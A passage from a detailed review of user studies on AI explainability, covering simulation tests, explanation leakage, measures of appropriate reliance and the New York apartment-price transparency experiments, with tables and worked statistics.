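| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |

Only two of the twenty changes are statistically significant. LIME improved predictions on the income records by 11.25 points (p = 0.014), and prototypes improved them in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points (p = 0.032). Combining all the explanations did not clearly help, although participants rated the combination among the best. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may be useful only when people can see them next to the input they are judging, as they can in the counterfactual test but not in the forward test.

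Even the two successes are uncertain. The interval for LIME runs from about 2 to 20 points, and the one for prototypes from about 1 to 18. If no explanation had any effect, ten comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one false success about 40% of the time. Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

The failures are uncertain for the same reason. Each combination of dataset and explanation had only about four tests, and all participants on a dataset saw the same items. With margins of 8 to 13 points, the study would usually have missed a 5-point improvement in accuracy, which could still be useful. We can fairly conclude that none of these methods made the models easy to predict, but not that three of the five have no effect.

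A test with many participants can still give mixed results. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested explanations of image classifiers on 1,150 people and found that how much a given method helped varied widely across three scenarios.

### Explanations that give away the answer

In the forward simulation test proposed by Doshi-Velez and Kim, the participant sees the explanation and the input together. With many kinds of explanation, this makes the test trivial. Suppose the explanation for a loan applicant lists +0.6 for the credit record, −0.2 for income and +0.1 for age, with positive numbers counting toward "will repay". A participant can predict the model's output correctly by adding the numbers, even on a first encounter with the model. This is leakage, meaning that the explanation reveals the answer to the test without conveying how the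 model works.

People do predict a model's output by adding up the contributions shown in an explanation. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while they predicted a model's outputs from five attributes. Some saw coloured bars showing how far each attribute had pushed the output toward one label or the other. All of them ended up adding the bars, and one just checked which colour there was more of. In the main study, with 335 online participants, the researchers worked out which strategy best matched each person's answers. Apart from people who seemed to be answering at random, everyone who had these bars on the screen matched the adding strategy.

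The same researchers then simulated participants with these strategies and varied the number of practice examples from 1 to 13. When the bars were on the screen, the simulated participants scored as well after one example as after 13, so scores from that version of the test cannot measure what people have learned from practice.

Leakage can be much less obvious than a column of numbers. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) describes a "Trojan" explanation that highlights the first word of a text if the output is 0 and the second word if it is 1. It looks like ordinary highlighting, but a reader who worked out the code would predict every output. Sensible explanations also leak. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) estimates, using a language model as the reader, that reasons written by people reveal the answer about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on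 another. It is hard to explain why a film review is negative without revealing that it is, so this leakage is not a fault in the reasons. But if readers can see the explanations while predicting, a high score cannot show whether an explanation is good or is just a code for the output.

For this reason, researchers now usually withhold explanations while participants make their predictions. *ConSim* (2025), for example, describes a three-phase test that allows explanations only in the first two phases. In a counterfactual test, participants can still see the explanation, because it concerns the original input, whose output they already know. When a machine takes the test, withholding explanations of the test items may not be enough. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports that uninformative explanations that leak labels can score well even after researchers replace the class names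 with neutral ones.

What people learn from explanations can carry over to a test without them. In the *CoAX* study, participants who had practised with explanations generally did better on such a test than participants who had never had any, although which differences were significant varied by dataset. Between 32% and 65% of those who had practised with signed bars still added up bars from memory, and the others relied on a few attributes that they thought mattered.

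Explanations of a whole model are a harder case. In *Rules or Weights?*, one group learned a small decision tree that approximated the model for every input and agreed with it on 90% of the test items. These participants correctly predicted 78.7% of the model's outputs for mushrooms with the tree on the screen and 63.9% without it. The tree gives the answer only to someone who follows its branches, and following them is a way of understanding the model. This is close to Lipton's strict sense of simulatability, in which a person works through the model with it in front of them. Taking the tree away turns the exercise into a test of memory, so the lower score is not obviously the better measure of understanding. Participants who learned from weights did about equally well with and without them, which suggests that weights are easier to remember.

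### Can people understand a model they cannot predict?

Some of Hase and Bansal's students said they struggled to remember what they had learned until the prediction rounds. Pruthi and colleagues also attributed the lack of significant differences between many of the explanation methods to the small number of training examples, 16 or 32 by their count. They used machine students instead of people, since machines can train on thousands of examples. A machine student trained on 600 film reviews in which human experts had marked the decisive passages matched the experts' verdicts on 81.5% of new reviews, compared with 75.5% for one trained on the same reviews without the marks. So explanations can teach something that remains useful when they are no longer provided, at least to a machine with many examples.

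Other researchers have made the test easier for participants. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, first tried their test with medical data on 80 computer science students. The students could not remember the numerical thresholds or apply what they had learned to randomly chosen patients. For the main study, the researchers switched to income records with mostly verbal categories. After each explanation of the model's prediction for one person, participants predicted the model's output for a slightly altered version of that person's record.

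In that study, people who chose their own questions about the model did better in the final test than people who received all the answers in one report (p = 0.004), though the two groups had started at a similar level. The result needs some caution because the analysis covers only 107 of the 200 people recruited. Some were excluded because they explained their final answers by an attribute that had no influence on the model. They may have been inattentive, but they may also have tried hard and misunderstood the model, and the test was supposed to detect such misunderstanding.

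Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) made the more basic objection in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* that a person must know how all the influences on an output combine to predict it. Someone who has learned that a few words push the model one way understands something about it, but may still predict no better than before. The researchers therefore added a second task that needs only this partial knowledge.

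The models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Each of 173 participants worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with a test review after every two training reviews so that they had less to remember. They first guessed the model's output, then saw it and had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence in that output, without changing what the review said about the stay. The model's new output and confidence appeared as they typed. Words that influenced the model's output were highlighted in the training reviews but not in the test reviews.

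The table gives the results for BERT, a neural network for text. Integrated gradients is another method of scoring words. For the last two groups, the researchers trained a simple linear model to imitate BERT and used its word weights. The final group also saw a list of the 40 words that the linear model associated most strongly with genuine or fake reviews.

| Shown during training | Outputs guessed correctly | Test reviews flipped | Average fall in confidence, test reviews |
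|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Weights from the linear imitation | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| The same weights and 40 cue words | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

None of the explanations significantly improved guessing. However, the group shown the cue words was better at editing reviews to flip the model's output, succeeding on nearly a third of the test reviews, compared with an eighth in the control group. About one in five of their edits involved a cue word, even in the test, when they could no longer see the list. This group's guesses were slightly worse than the control group's. The 95% interval for the difference was −6.9 to +3.6 points, so the study is unlikely to have missed a large improvement in guessing.

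The guessing scores are even weaker than they look. People can tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones about 60% of the time, and BERT was right about 90% of the time. By the formula in the previous section, someone who ignores the model and judges only the review would match its output about 58% of the time, assuming that the person's errors are unrelated to the model's and that the sample had the usual share of model errors. All the groups in the study, including two that worked with a linear model, scored between 53% and 61%. However, the scores count every guess, including those that participants made before they had seen many explanations, which would dilute any late improvement.

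The linear model results show that success during training may not last once the explanations are removed. With the model's exact word weights highlighted, participants flipped 36.7% of the training reviews, compared with 8.2% in the control group. Without the highlighting, the figures were 16.0% and 15.0%. Participants who had trained with the highlighting kept a small advantage, about three points, in lowering the model's confidence. Arora and colleagues call this advantage significant in their text, but their table of estimates puts the p-value only below 0.1.

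Besides requiring only partial knowledge, editing is easier because participants knew the model's output before they started, so they knew which way to change it, and they could keep trying words and watching the confidence until something worked. The control group succeeded at some edits this way without any explanation. But every group had the same help, so the advantage of the cue-word group must come from what it had seen in training. Those participants had learned which words change the model's output, but not how to weigh the words already in a review. A rejected applicant who wants to know what to change could do a lot with knowledge of which inputs change the output, but a loan officer who wants to anticipate the model's next output needs to know how to weigh all the information in an application.

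### Taking away what people already know

Hotel reviews suited Arora and colleagues partly because people are bad at judging them, so participants have few firm opinions to project onto the model. Other researchers have gone further and tried to make prior knowledge useless. One easy way is to hide what the classes mean. Both studies by Bin Rawshan and colleagues gave the two classes neutral names, so that participants could not call a mushroom poisonous because it looked poisonous.

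*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) combined unfamiliar classes with hidden names. In its main task, participants saw a photograph of a bird and four explanations, each for a different unnamed species that the model might have chosen. They picked the explanation they thought belonged to the correct species. For two of the methods, they also picked the one they thought belonged to the model's output. Tomczyk and colleagues' bird study, described in the previous section, used much the same design but asked only about the correct species. The HIVE project comprised 19 studies with 50 participants each. It had no baseline without explanations, because participants would have had no basis for choosing among four unnamed options. Kim and colleagues instead compared the scores with the 25% expected from guessing.

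| Explanation and question | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM: which is the true species? | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Grad-CAM: which did the model choose? | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| BagNet: which is the true species? | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| BagNet: which did the model choose? | 50.4% | 30.0% |

When the model was wrong, people shown Grad-CAM heat maps identified its output more than half the time, but identified the true species only about as often as they would have by guessing. The heat maps revealed which species the model favoured but did not help people identify the bird. When the model was right, both questions had the same correct answer, and the scores were nearly equal.

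Even when an explanation leaks the model's output, people may not notice it, which is one reason to be careful about applying results from machine test-takers to humans. BagNet, for example, adds up the evidence in its heat map for each class and chooses the class with the highest total, so its output is always the option with the most strongly coloured map. Participants saw these maps but identified the output only half the time when the model was right and 30% of the time when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues think the maps for the leading classes look too similar for people to tell apart.

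*HIVE* kept the explanations on the screen and gave people no practice on the model's past outputs, so it measures how well people can read an explanation, not whether they can predict the model without one. Hiding the names does not remove all prior knowledge, since people can still judge whether a highlighted region looks like a sensible part of a bird.

Baer and colleagues also removed that possibility by using data that nobody could know anything about. They generated each curve as a random wander of 200 points, then added a peak for class A or a valley for class B over 30 of the points at a random position. The wandering itself produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants could hardly find the added one by eye. The highlight showed them where to look. It stayed visible in the test so that participants could use the explanation while predicting, but it did not give away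 the answer because it marked only the feature's position, not whether it was a peak or a valley.

The researchers registered their hypotheses, sample size and analyses in advance. The four groups of participants differed only in how much of the highlight covered the right stretch. Afterwards, the researchers asked each participant to describe the pattern the AI used.

| Highlight in the right place | Outputs predicted correctly | Participants who named the rule |
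|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 (27%) |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 (33%) |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 (4%) |

Compared with the fully correct highlight, accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70% and 16.5 points lower at 55%. These differences correspond to Cohen's d values of 0.76 and 0.87, which researchers usually consider large or nearly large. Cohen's d divides a difference by the typical spread of individual scores. Accuracy fell 8.1 points from 85% to 70% (d = 0.51). It did not fall significantly further from 70% to 55%, and the data rule out a drop of 10 points or more. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with an interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

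Participants learned unevenly, which the averages don't show. With fully correct highlights, they fell into two clusters, one predicting the model very well and the other close to guessing. In the two groups with the worst highlights, nobody got more than 75% right. Poor explanations therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who learned to predict the model, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

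At 85%, participants named the rule at least as often as with a perfect highlight, but 9 of the 17 who named it got fewer than 16 of the 20 predictions right. Those 9 may have known what to look for but looked partly in the wrong place, although some of the answers Baer and colleagues counted as correct were very brief. Every group had some highlight, so the study cannot show whether a badly placed one just fails to help or draws people away from a pattern they might have found themselves.

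## What a test against the true outcome measures

The user in an outcome test never has to predict the model's output, so the score is only indirect evidence of how well the user understands the model. How indirect it is depends mainly on when the user sees the output.

### Three versions of the test

In the simplest version, the loan officer sees an application and the model's output, then gives one answer. Researchers learn how often the officer agrees with correct outputs and disagrees with wrong ones, but not why. An officer who answers "will repay" when the model predicts the same may have thought hard about the output, copied it or ignored it.

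In another version, the officer answers alone, then sees the output and may revise. A changed answer is good evidence that the output had an effect. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used this before-and-after format and four used the single-answer format (some used both). But people who have committed to an answer may treat the output differently from people who see it from the start. Fogliato and colleagues compared the two formats in a study of predicting re-arrest and found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, re-analysed the data and think this conclusion should be reconsidered, because the best attainable score differed between the two groups.

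In the last version, the officer studies past cases with the model's outputs, and perhaps explanations, and later judges new applicants alone. The Social Security experiment by Shymanski and colleagues ended with a test of this kind. This version measures what people have learned about the task from the model, which they might also have learned from a good textbook. An officer who learned the model's rule perfectly and applied it to every applicant would score 100% on a simulation test but only a, the model's accuracy, on this one.

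### What goes into an aided score

When the output is on the screen, the user's accuracy depends on three quantities:

- a is the model's accuracy, as before;
- A is the share of the model's correct outputs that the user accepts;
- C is the share of its wrong outputs that the user corrects, meaning that the user gives the true answer instead.

Weighting the two rates by how often each case occurs gives

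aided score = a·A + (1 − a)·C.

A user who copies every output is right exactly when the model is, so A = 1, C = 0 and the user's score is a. If the model is right 90% of the time, this user scores 90% without knowing anything about the model or borrowers. An expert who ignores the output and judges 95% of applicants correctly, whether or not the model is right about them, has A = C = 0.95 and scores 95%, which is better than the model, without having learned anything about it.

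It is hard for a user to outperform a good model by correcting it, because the gain from corrections, (1 − a)·C, has to exceed the loss from rejecting correct outputs, a·(1 − A). If the model is 90% accurate, a user who rejects 5% of its correct outputs must correct more than 45% of its wrong ones to do better than copying the model.

The score people get with a model's help therefore needs to be compared with both the score people get alone and the score the model gets alone. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 students ten difficult puzzles that asked them to find the missing panel of a visual pattern. The AI was right on six of the ten. Students without it got 24.6% right, and the four groups with it got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The AI more than doubled accuracy, but copying all its answers would have scored 60%,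 about the same as the best group.

The model's accuracy also has to be measured on the same items as the users'. In a smaller before-and-after study, Cohen and colleagues told 27 students that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Students got 37.0% of the puzzles right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after an explanation. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. The percentages in the paper's appendix imply that the AI was right on only 108 of the 206 trials analysed there, or 52%, so students would have done only slightly better by copying its answers. Comparing their scores with the 76% figure would therefore overstate how far they fell short of the AI.

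In a third study, 80 students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI again got six right. Cohen and colleagues report both rates in the formula, and the formula reproduces the accuracies in the last column.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct outputs accepted (A) | Wrong outputs corrected (C) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
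| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the AI's own explanations took people past the 60% they would have got by copying. Both rates rose, and a greater willingness to agree can't explain this because it would have lowered C. The students may have understood the AI better, but the explanations could also have helped them with the logic of the questions. No group worked alone, so we can't tell how much of the logic the students already knew. The groups had only 20 students each, and the paper prints identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrections, probably by mistake, so the result for corrections is less certain.

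This was an unusual success. *ComplLLM* (2026) and other recent papers cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI do worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone.

### How far people follow the model, and when

The simplest measure of reliance is the share of cases in which the user's final answer matches the model's output. It is easy to calculate but does not determine the user's accuracy. In an example from *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), a model is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they override only the wrong outputs, and 33.3% if they override only correct ones. For any two-answer task, if the model's accuracy is a and a user follows a share r of its outputs, the user's accuracy can be anything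 from |a + r − 1| to 1 − |a − r|.

Matches also include coincidences. By the traditional measure, an officer over-relies on the model whenever the final answer matches a wrong output, even if the officer had already made the same mistake alone. Newer measures, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoid this by counting only cases in which the user's first answer and the output differ. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the four possible results:

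| First answer and model output | User keeps the first answer | User switches to the model |
|---|---|---|
| User right, model wrong | correct self-reliance | over-reliance |
| User wrong, model right | incorrect self-reliance | correct AI reliance |

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of top-row cases in which the user keeps their first answer, and relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of bottom-row cases in which the user switches. For numerical answers, researchers often use weight of advice, which measures how far a person's estimate moves toward the model's.

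RSR and RAIR have to be read together. A user who switches on a fraction s of disagreements, regardless of who is right, has a RAIR of s and an RSR of 1 − s, so the two add up to 1. Only a sum above 1 shows that the user can tell when to switch, and that ability may come from knowing the subject rather than the model.

People can also score higher just by agreeing with the model more often. If A rises by d and C falls by d, the aided score changes by (2a − 1)d, which is a gain whenever the model is right more than half the time. With a 90% accurate model, ten points of extra agreement, both when the model is right and when it is wrong, add eight points to the score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) found something similar on a small scale. Adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants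 overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%), and the effect on how often they followed advice did not differ detectably between correct and incorrect advice. The researchers caution against concluding that the explanations helped people tell the two apart.

### Following too much or choosing the wrong cases

A user can lose points by following the model too often or too rarely, or by following it on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues' 2024 framework separates these two kinds of error by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how that information relates to the true outcome.

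In a hypothetical test, a loan officer first answers alone on 100 applications. The officer and the model give the same answer on 60, and 57 of those answers are right. They disagree on the other 40, of which 10 are from self-employed applicants. The officer is right on 9 of those 10, and the model is right on 27 of the remaining 30. Alone, the model is right on 57 + 1 + 27 = 85 applications and the officer on 57 + 9 + 3 = 69.

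The baseline is 85, the better of these two scores, because anyone could get it by always using the same source. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker, who would trust the officer on the self-employed and the model on everyone else, and score 57 + 9 + 27 = 93. That means following the model on 30 of the 40 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 75%.

| How the officer settles the 40 disagreements | Follows the model | Expected score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
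|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the ideal decision-maker would | 30 | 93 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows the model on 30 chosen at random | 30 | 81 | 0 | 12 |
| Overrides it on the self-employed and ten others | 20 | 85 | 8 | 0 |
| Always follows the model | 40 | 85 | 8 | 0 |

The officer in the second row follows the model exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker, but does worse than someone who copies it. To find out why, Guo and colleagues calculate a third score, the best that anyone could get while following the model as often as this officer does. Reliance loss is the distance from the benchmark down to that score, and discrimination loss is the rest of the way down to the officer's actual score. With R for the benchmark, Rᵐ for the third score, B for the actual score and Δ for the distance between baseline and benchmark (8 points here),

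reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ)/Δ and discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B)/Δ.

The table gives the losses in points, before division by Δ. The last row shows that someone who always follows the model has no discrimination loss, because there is only one way to follow it every time. A low discrimination loss is therefore informative only if people sometimes follow the model and sometimes don't.

Guo and colleagues applied this to another team's LSAT experiment, in which people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations brought no further gain. That team suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it more often than they should have, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling them to trust the AI less would hardly have helped. In an experiment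 on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions, so no explanation could have made people using the AI much better than the AI alone.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every question or review is different. The main analysis treats each item's outcome as knowable in advance, which overstates how well an ideal decision-maker could do and can inflate discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues report that a more conservative method, which groups similar items, led to the same conclusions.

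Discrimination loss still doesn't isolate knowledge of the model. The officer who overrides the model on self-employed applicants gets the same score whether they noticed that it handles irregular incomes badly or just know a lot about self-employed borrowers.

### Judging explanations by the decisions they improve

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) think this ambiguity matters less than it seems. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, they argue that explanations should be judged by how much they improve decisions, and that measures such as predicting the model's output are only weakly tied to that purpose. They first prove that an ideal decision-maker who has all of the model's inputs gains nothing from its output or an explanation, because both are calculated from those inputs. An explanation can therefore help only people who don't already use all the useful information in the inputs. Guo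 and colleagues recommend first testing people without explanations, to find out how much of that information they fail to use in their answers.

In their re-analysis of the hotel review experiment, highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), while highlighting random words raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Random highlights contain no information about the model, so most of the gain probably came from something else. People may have accepted the AI's answer more often when it came with highlights, which would have helped them because the AI was far better at the task. The gain is useful if the goal is only better decisions, but it isn't evidence that people understood the model.

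How much people gain also depends on what information the model uses that they lack. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), 421 people estimated house prices before and after seeing a model's prediction. The two models tested were almost equally accurate, but one also used two features that the researchers had disguised so that participants couldn't interpret them. With a standard explanation plus highlights showing where the model added information that people lacked, participants reduced their error by 6.9 percentage points using the model with the disguised features and by 5.3 using the other. With the standard explanation alone, they did no better than with no explanation.

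The same paper re-analyses a study of deepfake videos and estimates how much of the available information each set of answers contained. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of it, people's own answers 15%, and the answers of people who had seen the AI's predictions 30%. So people did not use most of the information that the AI's predictions could have added. A raw accuracy score would not show this, because it does not include an estimate of how much information was available.

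### Predicting when the model will be wrong

Predicting a model's errors normally requires knowledge of both the model and the task. A lender who always knows which borrowers will repay still can't predict the model's errors without some idea of its output, and neither can someone who can predict every output but knows nothing about borrowers. Once users see the output, they only need to know the true outcome, which they can tell at a glance on an easy task. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) asked people to predict the failures of a model that answered questions about pictures. They hid the model's answers because anyone who saw an answer could have checked it against the picture.

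*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), the later version of this work, tested error prediction and forward simulation on the same model with 280 online workers. Each worker saw 100 pictures with one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?". Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others picked its exact answer from a list of 1,000. On the first 50 pictures, some groups learned after each prediction what the model had done. The last 50 pictures were the test, and nobody got feedback on them.

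| | Will the model be right? | What will it answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess every time | 58.3% (always "right") | 31.4% (its most common answer to that question) |
| Workers without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| Workers who had feedback on 50 pictures | 75.8% | 51.1% |

People learned a good deal from fifty examples about when the model was right and what it would answer. They noticed, for instance, that it answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime", and that it was bad at counting. They also scored well above a fixed guess, so they had learned more than how often the model was right or which answer it gave most often.

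The two columns don't show which kind of knowledge is easier to acquire, because the tasks used different pictures. For error prediction, each question had originally been asked about the picture it appeared with. For the other task, Chandrasekaran and colleagues paired questions and pictures at random, and earlier research suggests that about 79% of such pairs make no sense. A question about the color of an umbrella has no true answer if the picture has no umbrella, so belief projection is of little use. The 51% is therefore better evidence of knowledge about the model than it would be if the questions fit the pictures.

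Explanations made no significant difference on either task, whether workers saw heat maps of the regions that influenced the model or bars showing its confidence in its five most likely answers. The bars may have contained too little information. A small neural network given only those five numbers predicted the model's failures with 61% accuracy, barely better than always guessing that the model was right. With the probabilities of all 1,000 answers, it reached 81%.

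People can also learn a model's errors without understanding the task or the model's method. In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) designed a game in which workers checked objects on an assembly line for defects, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The rule for what counted as defective was random, so workers could learn only which objects Marvin got wrong, such as small circles. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and pressing a button to get the right answer earned nothing. Accepting advice therefore made money on average only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right.

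Each condition had 25 workers, and on average they came closer to ideal play as the game went on. One worker first learned to reject Marvin's advice on small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, and eventually worked out that colour didn't matter. Three things affected how well workers did:

- They earned more when a single combination of features described the errors (red and square) than when there were two (red and square, or small and circular).
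- They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features.
- They could cope with some randomness if Marvin was wrong on only 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and always right on the rest. When he was also wrong on 15% of the others, the share of workers who chose correctly stayed near 50%.

So two equally accurate models can differ in how easily people learn to work with them. But the payments may partly explain the last result. When Marvin was right 85% of the time outside the pattern, accepting his advice there earned workers only 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when he was always right, so they had little reason to work out when to accept it. Bansal and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers as probable spam, and some of those workers may have tried and failed to find the pattern.

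Outside such games, people start with expectations about the AI. Kelly and Smyth (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, found that people expect an AI to be better than other humans at answering questions, and to vary less from one type of problem to another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how such expectations change. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then estimated again. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate.

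Vafa and colleagues then used these patterns to calculate how well language models of the time would do if people used them only on questions they expected the models to answer correctly. When mistakes had serious consequences, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones, because a few good answers made people overconfident. The reasoning doesn't depend on those models, which are now outdated. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. Users who see the second model solve a hard calculus problem will trust it with the easier ones too, and may get more wrong answers than if they had used the first model only for arithmetic.

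## Apartment prices: better prediction of the model without better correction of its errors

Most of the experiments described so far gave each participant only one of the two tests, or used different items for each test. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, gave the same people both tests on the same items. In four preregistered experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated what New York apartments had sold for, with the help of a model. Those who could see the workings of a simple model were the best at predicting its output, but they didn't use it any better, and seeing the workings made people worse at correcting a large mistake by the model.

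### The same prices from four versions of a model

The apartments were on the Upper West Side of Manhattan and had sold between 2013 and 2015. Participants saw eight features of each one, including bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage and distance from the subway. The simpler model used only two of them:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The other model kept these numbers and added weights for the remaining six features. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then picked ordinary apartments that both models priced the same to the nearest $100,000, so any difference between groups on these apartments had to come from how the model looked.

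The first experiment had 1,250 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Four groups had a model, with either two or eight features, and either transparent (the weights were on the screen) or opaque. A fifth group had no model. The groups with a model practised on ten apartments, seeing the model's price, giving their own estimate and then learning the actual price. The test consisted of twelve new apartments, with three steps for each:

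1. The participant guessed the model's price. The transparent groups could see the weights while doing so.
2. The participant saw the model's price and rated their confidence in it.
3. The participant estimated the actual sale price.

The first ten test apartments were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which made the models' prices much too high because each bathroom added $350,000.

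### Three distances in dollars

An estimate of a price is rarely exactly right, so the researchers measured how far off it was. Let m be the model's price, a the actual price, u_m the participant's guess of the model's price and u_a the participant's own estimate of the actual price. Then

- simulation error is |m − u_m|, the result of the simulation test;
- deviation is |m − u_a|, a measure of reliance that is small when people follow the model;
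- prediction error is |a − u_a|, the result of the outcome test.

Apartment 11, the first of the two unusual ones, had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-feature model predicted a price of $700,000 + $750,000 − $260,000 = $1,190,000. The apartment had sold for $649,000, so the prediction was $541,000 too high.

One hypothetical person, the copier, works out the model's price exactly and then uses it as their own estimate. Another, the buyer, knows apartments but not the model. The buyer expects the model to add little for a second bathroom in such a small apartment, and guesses that it will predict $800,000. On seeing the model's much higher price, the buyer ignores it and estimates $700,000.

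| | Copier | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Guess of the model's price | $1,190,000 | $800,000 |
| Own estimate | $1,190,000 | $700,000 |
| Simulation error | $0 | $390,000 |
| Deviation | $0 | $490,000 |
| Prediction error | $541,000 | $51,000 |

The copier does perfectly on the simulation test and terribly on the outcome test, and the buyer does the reverse. The buyer's mistake about the model is realistic. Participants with opaque models underestimated the price the model would predict for the unusual apartments, apparently because they assumed it would take the odd layout into account, which looks like belief projection.

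A large deviation is not always a good sign, even when the model is badly wrong. Someone who answered $1,600,000 for apartment 11 would deviate from the model by $410,000 and have a prediction error of $951,000.

### Easier to predict, but no more useful

The table shows the average errors on the ten ordinary apartments in the first experiment. The average sale price was about $1.2 million.

| Model shown | Simulation error | Deviation | Prediction error |
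|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, transparent | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, transparent | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, opaque | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, opaque | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The transparent two-feature model was by far the easiest to predict, as the researchers had expected (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001). But the transparent eight-feature model was the hardest (t(994) = 7.96, p < 0.001), so transparency helped people predict the model only when they had little to read. A t statistic is a difference divided by its standard error, and values beyond about ±2 usually count as significant.

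Both transparent models are simulatable in Lipton's strict sense, since anyone can calculate the output with a few multiplications and additions. Participants could therefore work out the answer to the simulation test from the weights on the screen. Even so, their average error with two features was $132,000, so many of them can't have done the calculation correctly, if they did it at all.

The researchers had also predicted that people would follow the transparent two-feature model more closely than the opaque eight-feature one. They found no significant difference in how far people deviated from the two models (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5). But these models differ in both transparency and number of features, and the appendix to an earlier version of the paper separates the two effects. On average, people deviated about $12,000 more from transparent models than from opaque ones (F(1, 994) = 5.83,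 p = 0.016; F is similar to t but can also compare more than two groups). The difference is only about 1% of the average price, and it was not one of the registered hypotheses, but it goes against the idea that seeing how a model works makes people more willing to follow it.

All four groups with a model did much better on the outcome test than the group without one (t(1245) = 15.28, p < 0.001), and they did not differ significantly from one another (F(3, 994) = 2.43, p = 0.06). None did as well as the model, whose average error on these apartments was about $180,000, so people would have done better by copying its predictions. The same was true in many of the studies in the previous section.

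### The apartments with too many bathrooms

The researchers invented Apartment 12, a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment of 726 square feet, because no real apartment in their data led both models to make the same large mistake. Both models priced it at about $1.5 million. It had no actual price, so the researchers could measure only how far people's estimates were from the model's.

The researchers had expected transparency to help people correct the model's errors, although they registered the hypothesis without a direction. Instead, people with transparent models deviated less from the inflated price than people with opaque ones (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003). The effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

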